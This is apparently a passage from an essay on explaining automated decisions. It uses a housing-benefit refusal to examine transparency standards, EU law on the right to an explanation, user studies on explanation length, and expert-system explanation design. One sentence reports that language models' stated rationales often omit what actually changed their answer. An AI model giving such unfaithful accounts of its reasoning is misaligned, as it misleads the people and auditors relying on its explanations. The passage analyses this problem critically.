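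Level 4 for investigators responds to a real problem. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* points out that the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. The housing record would roughly match level 4 because it contains a reason for treating the overtime as income, but that reason is mistaken about the evidence. An assessor only has to establish whether the feature that a level requires is present, so a record with mistaken reasons can still meet level 4.

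The standard's definition of transparency requires honesty, which Winfield and colleagues take to exclude deceptive as well as false information. On that reading, the claimant's sentence might fail the honesty requirement even though every word of it is true, but an assessor would have to compare it with the record to find out. The levels for each group are independent, so a system could score well for both users and investigators while giving them conflicting accounts.

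The working group that drafted the standard also argued over whether a log is enough or readers need an explanation that puts it in context. The difficulty was that a system-generated explanation is an interpretation, and may introduce errors or biases that the log does not contain. Anyone who summarizes a saved record takes the same risk.

A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want organisations to state the level for each group. They advise assessing the harm a failure could cause before choosing the levels. For a hospital vacuum cleaner, they judge that a log of decisions without reasons would be enough, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. A system that can take away someone's housing support surely needs to log its reasons as well.

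Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who build such systems, using the August 2021 draft, whose relevant parts hardly changed before publication. Participants considered transparency important and hard to achieve, and welcomed help with it, but many did not find the draft's recommendations for users particularly appropriate.

### The UK standard and guidance

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has two tiers. According to Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), they came from a recommendation in a study that the government used to develop the standard. Tier 1 is for the general public, and each answer should ideally be no longer than a couple of sentences. Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists, researchers and civil society groups, and takes up eight further sheets of the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard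 template* (2021). The government publishes both tiers, so anyone who wants more detail than Tier 1 gives can read Tier 2.

The standard is mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. It is recommended for the rest of the public sector. It applies to tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect, such as a score that helps a department decide who is eligible for benefits.

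However, both tiers describe a system without explaining any individual decision. The guidance illustrates this with an invented council that uses an algorithm to allocate school places. A parent who read the council's entry would learn that the algorithm applies published admissions criteria, including the family's preferences and the distance to the school, but not why their own child missed a place. Similarly, an entry for the housing system might reveal that it treats overtime as recurring unless a document suggests otherwise. A journalist could write a story about that, and a lawyer who read it would know what to ask for, but the claimant would still have to guess that the policy had affected her.

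The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces UK data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, have published guidance that covers individual decisions. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) separates explanations of the process, meaning how an organisation designed and ran its system, from explanations of the outcome in a particular case. The guidance is advisory, and its account of the law is partly out of date because it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions.

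### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The main authority on what the explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK in the judgment, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found against D&B, which had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

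That ruling became final, but D&B supplied nothing further. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged the council in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what D&B owed her. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that D&B had used for each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
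- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted D&B to supply a list of the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check all this.

The Vienna court also noticed that the information D&B had given CK, including her score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the profiling that the operator relied on had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation she received therefore contradicted the actual result, and she had no means of finding out why.

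The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union about Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The organisation must give the explanation in a concise and intelligible form, and it can't claim that its system is too complex to explain. The explanation is meant to let people use their rights to state their view of the decision and to contest it.

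Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So an organisation can't satisfy the law by sending the claimant its audit file. The Court added that, for profiling like D&B's, the national court might find it enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result.

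On its own, a statement of that kind could mislead the housing claimant. An office could write, "Your claim would have succeeded if your average income had been 60 a month lower." This is correct, and she would learn exactly how different data would have changed the result. But like the sentence she actually received, it leaves out the assumption about overtime. The requirement to explain the principles actually applied is more demanding because the office would also have to disclose that it treated a single month's overtime as recurring.

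The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful. An organisation that uses a fixed scoring formula can meet this requirement by looking up the formula. One that uses a language model may have only the model's stated rationale, and the hint tests showed that models often omit what changed their answer. The organisation could send out such a rationale in good faith and still fail to explain the decision.

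The Court was less generous about letting people check what they receive. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to verify it. The Court replied that another part of Article 15 lets people see their personal data and confirm that it is correct. It did not adopt the expert's list, but it held that CK's right would include an explanation of any difference between the actual result and the one D&B had given her. A claimant who can show that two accounts of her decision disagree therefore has a basis for demanding an explanation.

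The Court also held that an organisation which believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the supposedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. It may order full or partial disclosure, but the balancing should not end in a refusal to provide any information at all. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a country to settle the matter in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

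The organisation's claim of secrecy is therefore not enough, because someone independent can examine the information. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for their work, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The authority then does the auditor's job on the person's behalf, but it can only examine what the organisation has saved.

This right is limited because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those "based solely on automated processing". An office might argue that the rules don't apply to its refusals because a caseworker signs them. That argument looks weak if the caseworker saw only the final figure and signed everything, but a claimant would have to find that out and prove it.

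### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits, so the housing system would qualify in an EU country. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

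Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system runs. For most systems, the article does not list what each entry must contain, and it does not mention reasons. The housing system could probably comply by logging the payslips it read and the average it calculated, without recording why it counted the overtime.

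Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks, how to interpret its output, and how to collect and read the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe features that help explain the output. They go to the housing office, and the claimant has no right to them under this article.

Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefits dispute, because a claimant who learns about the overtime a year later may find that the office has lawfully deleted the log. Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when they use certain high-risk systems to make, or help make, decisions about them.

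Article 86 comes closest to requiring a user-level explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of one of these systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right still applies when a caseworker signs it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly covers cases that the GDPR does not. The Act does not define "main elements", but an assumption that reversed the outcome ought to be one of them.

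Most of these duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. It is less clear when Article 86 applies, because it is in a different chapter from the duties on logs and instructions. A claimant who wants an explanation today would do better to rely on the GDPR.

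## How much detail helps a reader

Designers often assume that a more detailed explanation makes people trust a system, understand it and notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by showing people shorter and longer explanations of the same system, but they have measured four different outcomes:

- preference, or which explanation people would choose
- trust, or how far they say they would rely on the system
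- understanding, or whether they can describe what the system does
- error-catching, or whether they notice that an answer or a step is wrong

Many studies measure understanding by asking people how well they think they understand, which is really a measure of confidence.

A reader can do well on some of these outcomes and badly on others. The housing claimant might prefer her one-sentence refusal to a page of rules, trust it because the average matches her payslips, and understand the calculation, but she would still miss the assumption about overtime. Catching errors matters most to her and to an auditor, but few researchers have measured it.

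### Springer and Whittaker's mood meter

Springer and Whittaker, who proposed progressive disclosure for AI explanations, based the idea on two studies of the E-meter, a program that estimates how positive a piece of writing is. Its model gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight, and the score changes as the user types them. Two versions of the program used this same model. One showed only a gauge, which filled up and turned greener as the writing became more positive. The other also coloured each word according to its weight.

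In Study 1, the researchers analysed the responses of 74 people recruited online. Participants first watched animations of both versions and rated how accurate they expected each to be. They expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate, rating it 4.57 on average against 4.24 for the gauge alone. They then used each version to write about a recent emotional experience, and split evenly, 37 to 37, on which they would rather use again. Their trust and their scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the two versions, although 13 people complained that the colours were distracting.

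Predicting accuracy and choosing a version are different questions, so the even split doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The reasons people gave are more informative. One participant chose the gauge after seeing that the program had marked "isolated", the word that expressed their most negative thought, as unimportant. The gauge ignored the word too, but didn't show that it had. Of the people who preferred the gauge, 24 per cent wrongly said it took the whole of their writing into account, when both versions only weighed individual words.

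So hiding the errors in individual words seems to have raised some people's opinion of the system in two ways. People who see only a gauge can check only whether the overall score feels about right, and it often will even if the program has misread several words. They may also imagine that the program uses a better method than it does, just as a claimant who sees only her average income may suppose that the system considered her whole work history. The E-meter did not deserve a high opinion, since its estimates were off by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale when the researchers tested the model, and the users most impressed by the gauge had the least chance of discovering this. However, the evidence that hiding errors raised people's opinions is a set of comments, and the researchers did not test whether people with the gauge caught fewer errors.

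Study 2 was a set of interviews with 12 students. Six saw the coloured words as they typed. The other six saw them only after they had finished writing and pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students thought the program coloured too many words and wanted it to colour only the strongly emotional ones. Some also objected to correct details. The model gives the word "I" a slightly negative weight, which fits research linking first-person pronouns to low mood, but students took this for a mistake.

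Four of the 12 thought the gauge and the coloured words contradicted each other. They expected the gauge to reflect the proportion of green words, but the model adds up the words' weights. Suppose a text has four green words weighted +2 each and one red word weighted −10. The total is 8 − 10 = −2, so the gauge shows a negative mood although most of the coloured words are green. One student eventually worked out that a single word, "upset", was lowering the gauge.

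Explanations at two levels of detail can agree and still look inconsistent to someone who doesn't know how the details combine. A claimant who opened the auditor's page would see that two of her three payslips, for 1,850 and 1,900, are below the limit of 2,000. If she assumed that the system goes by the majority of payslips, the refusal would look like a mistake. A short explanation should therefore say, as hers does, that the system averages the payslips.

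One student who had pressed the button tried to press it again, hoping for bullet points on why the program worked as it did. Springer and Whittaker based a design on this. The first press would show a sentence about the method, the second would show a few of the most influential words, and later presses would show the remaining words and details of the model. They left testing it to future work.

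### Earlier results on completeness and trust

*Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) separates two properties that people often combine when they call an explanation detailed. An explanation is sound if everything it says about how the system works is true, and complete if it tells the whole truth. Completeness mattered more than soundness for people's mental models, meaning their working ideas of what a system does. Certain kinds of added information improved these models and, to the researchers' surprise, also made people more likely to feel that an explanation was worth the effort of reading.

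This test measured understanding, and the results suggest that completeness helps more than soundness. The claimant's letter is sound but badly incomplete. A sentence that mentioned the overtime would probably give her a better idea of why the claim failed, even if it got the average slightly wrong.

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) tested how the amount of explanation affected trust in an online course where students graded each other's essays and software adjusted the grades. According to WARC, a marketing information service, 103 students took part. One group saw only their grade. A second group also read how the software corrected for harsh or lenient graders, and a third saw all of this plus the original peer grades and the adjustments.

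The amount of information made no difference to trust among students who got about the grade they expected. Students who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation of the process. But also seeing the original grades removed this benefit. People often cite the result as evidence that too much transparency damages trust.

Kizilcec's study is a weak argument for telling people less. It measured trust by asking students how well they understood the grading, how fair and how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. A lower score could reflect a change in any of these four answers. A student might also have had a good reason to trust the system less after seeing the original grades. Similarly, the housing claimant would surely, and rightly, trust the system less if she learned that it had treated one month's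 overtime as permanent.

### Summaries and detailed explanations

*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of progressive disclosure, an experiment with 32 people. The explanations described the data used to train an AI system, including who had collected it and what it was meant for. The researchers independently varied whether the explanation was a summary or a detailed account, and whether people saw all of it at once or opened parts on request.

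People preferred the detailed explanations and reported more trust, a stronger sense of fairness and better understanding, although the detail took more mental effort. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that effort, perhaps because a reader who opens every part has just as much to read and must also decide what to open. It did make people feel they had learned more.

Anik and Bunt concluded from these results that designers should embrace detail, but their companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), warns that people may have overestimated how much they understood. Anik and Bunt had tried to measure understanding directly by asking participants to criticise the system and scoring the accuracy of the criticisms. But participants drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information, so the scores did not measure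 understanding well. Participants also overlooked parts of the detailed explanations. They reported moderate effort (3.5 on a 7-point scale), and their answers had no real consequences.

A page on Anik's website, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes the same experiment differently. It says that people preferred the summaries, and that progressive disclosure reduced the effort of reading the detail to about that of reading a summary. The published abstract contradicts both claims and is the safer source.

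Older work also gives reason to doubt that people generally prefer detail. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2018 study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers and left them less satisfied. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people valued detailed explanations for their transparency, but too much text or too many numbers often tired and confused them. They wanted to know why an outcome occurred and how they might change it. A long description of training data may be easier to read than a long list of figures.

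*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) compared showing people three kinds of explanation of a model one after another with showing them all together. The participants were ten novices and ten experts. The study was designed to assess usability and satisfaction, so it can't show whether pacing the explanations helps people catch errors.

### Structured views of long reasoning

Reasoning traces are harder to read because they can run to thousands of words. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, and shows a one-sentence summary of each. Readers can open a phase to see shorter summaries within it, and open those to see the original text. One version arranges the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other as a timeline.

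Eighteen people, most of them from technical fields, used both versions of the tool and the plain text, with a different problem for each. They then described the model's strategy, and two researchers scored the descriptions from 0 to 2 without knowing which format each was based on. The median score was 1.5 with either version and 1 with the plain text. People found the work less demanding with the blocks than with the plain text, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the structured views.

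The tool did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. With the plain text, 17 of 18 people judged correctly, compared with 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy, so there was almost no room for improvement. Part of the gain in understanding also came from the tool's design. People estimated much more accurately how much of the trace was checking, but the tool displayed that share on the screen.

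Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, directly tested how well readers catch errors. They showed 125 students school maths solutions, most of which contained a deliberate mistake. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats: plain text, highlighted text that readers stepped through, lines resembling computer code, or a graph that linked each quantity to the next. The students judged whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, pointed out the faulty step.

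| Format | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The column on the right is the better evidence. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have been right 90 per cent of the time, more than the average for any group. Guessing would have helped much less in finding the faulty step, where students who saw the graph scored 19 percentage points higher than those who saw plain text. The statistics need some caution because the paper prints the same test result for three different measures, probably a copying error. Differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant.

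Zhou and colleagues rearranged the reasoning but kept its content largely the same. Their experiment therefore suggests that an auditor might gain more from a well-organised page than from a longer one. The graph of the housing record would show at a glance that the average depends on the overtime rationale, whereas a reader of the auditor's table has to work that out.

A graph still doesn't show the auditor whether the rationale is right. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) studied people diagnosing errors in long traces, some with more than a hundred steps. They first asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example. Some users started with the model's plan, and others with its key assumptions or its repetitions. Many found the trace too long and poorly organised, and they recommended a shorter format that highlights assumptions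 and turning points.

The researchers then built a tool that flags suspicious steps and draws the connections between them, and interviewed 16 people who tried it on two cases. The participants gave it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps, but they had just been shown how it worked and there was no comparison group, so the rating doesn't establish how many errors people would catch. Their comments are more useful, and suggest that factual errors were easy to diagnose because the tool supplied evidence from the web, while subtle errors of logic took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. Participants also found it easier to spot a suspicious step than to explain why it was wrong.

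One participant traced a wrong answer back to a statistic that the model had introduced with "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the figure as if it were confirmed, though the model had found no new evidence. The housing system's overtime assumption similarly became an income of 2,060. The participant could spot the unsupported statistic only because the trace included the original caveat, which a summary of the later steps would have left out.

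The studies differ widely in what they measured:

| Study | Preference | Trust | Understanding | Error-catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Whittaker | Choice of version | Ratings | Interviews | Not tested |
| Kulesza and colleagues | Views on cost and benefit | Not the focus | Mental models | Not the focus |
| Kizilcec | Not the focus | Ratings | One self-rating, within trust | Not the focus |
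| Anik and Bunt | Stated preference | Ratings | Self-ratings and criticisms | Not tested |
| Felder and colleagues | Stated preference | Confidence ratings | Scored answers | Easy questions only |
| Zhou and colleagues | Ratings | Not tested | Self-ratings | Scored answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings | Not tested | Self-ratings | Self-ratings |

### The case for detail on request

The argument for progressive disclosure is that a short explanation, with more detail on request, serves everyone, because hurried readers can stop early and careful ones can read on. This works only if readers know when they need more detail, open it, and can use what they find.

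Readers seem to look for more detail mainly when something surprises them. Springer and Whittaker's participants formed a simple idea of how the program worked and questioned it only when the program seemed to contradict it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports a similar pattern from an exploratory analysis. People made their own choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, and how much attention they paid to an explanation depended on how surprising it was.

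A misleading summary may not surprise the reader. The refusal may surprise the claimant, but her surprise fades when she sees that the figure in the letter matches her payslips. She then has no reason to ask for more detail, although she needs it more than someone whose letter contains an obvious mistake.

There is little evidence on how often people open the detail unprompted. Six of Springer and Whittaker's students pressed the button, but during an interview about the program. The people who used ReTrace had questions to answer, some of which required the original text. Before the main study, Felder and colleagues tried early versions on four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualisation. All four read the summaries first and opened only some of the detail. One said, "I would just not click the other small boxes." A participant in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*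 (2025), a design study that considered people working busy shifts, reported that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence.

A housing office could easily count how many claimants open the longer explanation. If only one in twenty did, the office would know that nearly all claimants read only the short letter. Until it has such a figure, it should write the letter assuming that most claimants will read nothing else.

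Whether readers can use the detail depends on what they have to check. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study could find faulty steps in school maths because everything they needed was on the screen. Judging whether overtime recurs takes evidence from outside the explanation. The claimant has that evidence, but an auditor with more expertise may not. Designers who hide the detail from claimants with little technical knowledge may be hiding it from the people best able to correct it.

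More explanation can also make people less critical. The survey that described the 2018 study also cites a 2021 experiment with over 1,500 participants. People who saw an explanation with each of a model's recommendations were more likely to accept them, even when the recommendations were wrong. A claimant may take a long, orderly explanation as a sign that someone has checked the decision carefully.

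Detail on request therefore works well for readers who already suspect a problem and know something relevant to it. It does little for readers who stopped suspecting a problem after reading the short explanation, so they depend on what its first few sentences contain.

### Professional auditors

No published experiment appears to have had professional auditors verify AI decisions from explanations of different lengths. Most of the participants described here were students, online workers or people recruited through universities. The four experts in ReTrace's pilot were perhaps the closest to auditors, but they gave feedback on a prototype and had no duty to approve or reject anything.

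Auditors might behave differently. Their job is to look for errors, so they have reason to open the detailed explanation even when a decision doesn't surprise them, and they can request documents that the explanation leaves out. But they review many similar files, and an auditor who has approved fifty sound decisions may read the next one quickly.

A useful experiment would give auditors a set of benefit decisions with a short account, a full page or the whole record. About half the decisions should be sound, so that rejecting everything would score only 50 per cent. The researchers would count the errors auditors caught and the sound decisions they wrongly rejected. Some errors should be visible in the record, such as a citation to the wrong rule. Others should resemble the remark about last year's payslips, which the housing system never saved. Auditors could catch those only by asking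 for evidence from outside the record, so the experiment would also show whether a longer explanation makes them more likely to ask or leaves them satisfied with what they have.

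## Generating explanations of different length from one record

Most claimants will probably read only the first few sentences of an explanation, so it matters how a writer shortens the full record. People and programs can use the same four operations: selecting, merging steps, generalising and rewording.

### Four ways to shorten an account

Selecting means keeping some artefacts and leaving out the rest, as the letter to the housing claimant left out the overtime. It doesn't change what it keeps, so it can't make a true statement false, but it can still mislead.

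Merging replaces a chain of steps with one statement that connects the first step to the last. The housing system started from the payslips, assumed that the overtime would recur, and then calculated the average. A merged version might be "Your payslips give a countable income of 2,060 a month". This leaves out the assumption about overtime, so the reader can't tell that the figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

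Generalising replaces specific details with a broader statement. For example, "480 of overtime in one month out of three" might become "Your recent pay included overtime". The broader statement follows from the payslips, but it would also be true of someone who had worked overtime every month for a year. It also gives the claimant no figure to check.

Rewording puts the same content in different, usually plainer, words. The rationale "overtime treated as recurring, since nothing says otherwise" could fairly become "We assumed that your overtime will recur". "We found no sign that your overtime was a one-off" sounds similar but implies that somebody looked for one.

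A program can select and merge by following the links in the record. Generalising and rewording produce new text, so someone has to judge whether the new version still follows from the original.

### A model of the record and the explanation

A simple model makes that judgement more precise:

> record: G = (A, L)
>
> explanation: E = {(s₁, R₁), …, (sₙ, Rₙ)}, where each Rᵢ is a subset of A

A is the set of artefacts and L is the set of links between them, where an arrow from one artefact to another means that the system used the first to make the second. Each s is a statement in the explanation, and the matching R is the set of artefacts it is based on. A statement is admissible only if those artefacts support it, meaning that anyone who accepted them and knew nothing else about the case would have to accept the statement too.

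The table tests four statements, using the step numbers on the auditor's page.

| Statement | Rests on steps | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Your three payslips average 2,060 | 3, 5 | Yes |
| We treated your overtime as recurring | 4 | Yes |
| Your overtime recurs | 3, 4 | No |
| We found no sign that your overtime was a one-off | 4 | No |

The last three rows show that a rationale supports only the statement that the system gave this reason. A citation, by contrast, supports a statement about what a document contains, and a calculation supports its result, given the inputs. A writer may therefore report the assumption as one the system stated, but may not claim that the system made it.

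The condition applies to one statement at a time, so the claimant's original letter passes even though it leaves out the overtime. It also takes the record as given, so an accurate report of a mistaken rationale passes too.

To deal with the first limit, the writer needs a rule about what to include. A good rule is to include every decisive step where the evidence in the record allowed a different answer. In the housing record, only step 4 meets this test. Including every decisive step would not shorten the explanation much, because almost every step in that record is decisive. For example, the claim would also have succeeded if the limit had been 2,100 or the first payslip had been for 1,600.

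### Producing three levels

A generator, meaning a program that writes explanations from a record, could then work as follows:

1. Choose the reader. This sets the maximum length and determines which artefacts the reader may see.
2. Select the artefacts. Start at the outcome and follow the links backwards. Take the decisive steps that the evidence leaves open, then the evidence for them, then other steps until the space runs out. If the open steps alone don't fit, allow more space.
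3. Put them in order. An auditor should meet each artefact after the ones it was made from, so as to check it on the way. A claimant should get the outcome first.
4. Write the sentences. Where the selection has skipped steps between two artefacts, merge them. Then test each sentence against the artefacts it rests on, and rewrite any that they do not support.
5. Attach the links. Each sentence should link to everything it rests on, including the steps merged into it. Otherwise a reader who opens the sentence can't find what it skipped.

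For the housing claim, it would help to tell readers what the average would have been without the overtime. The record has the figures for this but not the sum, so the generator runs 5,700 / 3 = 1,900 and saves it as step 7, marked as made after the decision. The two shorter accounts then look like this:

| Reader | Statement | Rests on steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | We refused your claim because we counted your 480 of overtime as recurring income, which brought your average to 2,060 a month, over the limit of 2,000. | 1 to 6 |
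| Claimant | Without the overtime your average would have been 1,900, and your claim would have succeeded. | 1, 7 |
| Caseworker | The result depends on whether the claimant's overtime recurs. | 1, 2, 5, 7 |
| Caseworker | The payslips show overtime in one month out of three. | 3 |
| Caseworker | The system assumed that it recurs. Its recorded reason is that nothing says otherwise. | 4 |
| Caseworker | The average is 2,060 with the overtime and 1,900 without it. The limit is 2,000. | 1, 5, 7 |

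The auditor gets the original six steps in full, followed by step 7. Another column shows what each step was derived from. The assumption comes from steps 2 and 3, the average from steps 3 and 4, and the refusal from steps 1 and 5.

The claimant's version keeps the word "recurring", although "regular" would be plainer. The test in rule 4(b) is whether overtime recurs, so she would have to argue that point. Someone who works overtime every December could honestly deny that it is regular and still fail the test.

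### Replaying the rules

Designers of expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, had to choose between explanations that described the program's steps and explanations better suited to the reader. MYCIN advised doctors on infectious diseases in the 1970s, and its explanations described its steps.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN built a "history tree" during each consultation. Each node was a goal, such as identifying an organism, and stored the questions and rules the program had tried in order to reach it. The tree also recorded which rules had failed and why. Designers now tend to discard such failed attempts, but MYCIN could use them to explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion.

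In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor could type WHY to learn the reason for the question, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. Under this rule, there was strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to the enterobacteriaceae if it had three properties, which earlier steps had established, and the infection had not come from the hospital. A second WHY moved one level up the tree, to the rule that would use this category to identify the organism. HOW moved down, to the rules or answers behind an earlier finding. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established one laboratory result, it replied that the doctor had supplied it.

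MYCIN's designers wrote each rule from a library of 60 building blocks, and each block had a matching English phrase with blanks to fill. MYCIN could therefore translate a new rule into English without anyone writing new text for it. The translation also closely matched what the program had done, because the program worked from the same rule.

But the explanations could only be as informative as the rules. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, give the example of a rule that recommends carbenicillin together with a second antibiotic for a serious infection. The two drugs work better in combination, but the rule doesn't mention this because MYCIN could choose the right treatment without that information. A student who asked for the rule therefore wouldn't learn why MYCIN recommended both drugs.

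In *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004), Lacave and Diez note that it was hard to get a coherent argument from MYCIN once it had chained many rules together. Doctors could add a number to WHY to get a summary of several rules at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe report that doctors seldom did this. Wallis and Shortliffe thought the program should determine automatically when a summary would help.

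### Rating steps to suit the reader

Wallis and Shortliffe, whose work first appeared in 1982, built a prototype that made this choice from ratings. The system's builders gave each concept a score for complexity and another for importance. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. If E is the user's expertise, the program mentioned a concept when

> E ≤ complexity ≤ E + 2, or importance ≥ E + 2

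It always mentioned both ends of the chain and merged whatever it skipped. Each request for more detail raised the upper limit on complexity by 2.

The example is a chain of eight concepts that leads from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones. For a user with expertise 3, the program mentioned only one concept between the ends, hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood), which has a complexity of 3. When the user asked for more detail, the complexity limit rose from 5 to 7, which added the breakdown of bone (6) and calcium in the urine (7). For a user with expertise 6, the first explanation included those two concepts and a more technical one with a complexity of 8. Hypercalcemia was too simple to qualify for this user, but the program kept it because its importance was rated 8.

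The prototype also rated the complexity of the rules. If a rule connected two simple concepts in a complicated way, the program added a stored passage to explain the connection. This would suit the housing case, where everyone understands "overtime" and "recurring" but the step from one to the other needs explaining.

The merged sentences left out how certain the connections were. For example, "Renal stones are caused by hypercalcemia" combines three rules with certainty factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying these along the chain, as in MYCIN's method, gives 0.45, but the sentence states the connection without qualification.

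The importance ratings are a more serious problem for decisions about individuals. The builders rate each concept when they add it to the system, before there is a case to explain. In a housing system, overtime would get a low rating because it makes no difference to most claims, and the program could then omit it when explaining a claim that depends on it. Wallis and Shortliffe acknowledge that changeable ratings would be more flexible. Their formula also drops important concepts for experts, who presumably know them already. At expertise 7, hypercalcemia would need an importance of 9 to stay in the chain, so it would be dropped. A medical expert can fill in the missing physiology, but an auditor couldn't know from expertise alone that this particular refusal rests on an assumption.

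### Rebuilding the explanation

MYCIN and the prototype both drew their explanations from the chain of rules. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued for building a separate line of explanation. Their argument, filled out from Wick's *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (1994) and from Lacave and Diez's review, runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation that retraces a system's detailed steps mostly suits the engineers who maintain it, and end users need something else.
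2. To show an end user why an answer is right, a writer often has to reorganise the steps substantially and add information that the system did not use.
3. Human experts do both. They can't recall every detail of how they solved a problem, so they piece together an account from what they remember and from other knowledge, such as textbooks.
4. This freedom may be part of the reason that human explanations are so good.
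5. Explaining is therefore a problem in its own right, and a system should solve it with a separate process that has its own knowledge.

Their prototype, REX, followed this plan. As Lacave and Diez describe it, the expert system produced clues about its reasoning, and a filter chose which clues to pass on. A second module searched a separate body of knowledge for concepts to justify them, and a third put the result into English.

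The first two premises are persuasive. A program's path to an answer can include dead ends and shortcuts, and the carbenicillin rule shows that an accurate replay can leave out the reason that makes an answer right. But a rebuilt account may justify a decision without showing how the system made it. Wick openly accepts this possibility, suggesting that if a system's strategy is too complicated for the user, the explanation could substitute one that is easier to understand. Kühn and Birk went further in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*. Their tool ignored the record of how the system had solved the problem and reconstructed possible lines of reasoning that would justify the result.

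In the housing case, a program of this kind might have data showing that many employers need extra staff hours at certain times of year. It could generate the explanation that the claimant's overtime will probably recur because her industry has a busy season every spring. That is a better argument than a lack of evidence to the contrary, but it played no part in the system's decision. The claimant might spend her appeal showing that her employer has no busy season and leave the actual weakness in the decision unchallenged.

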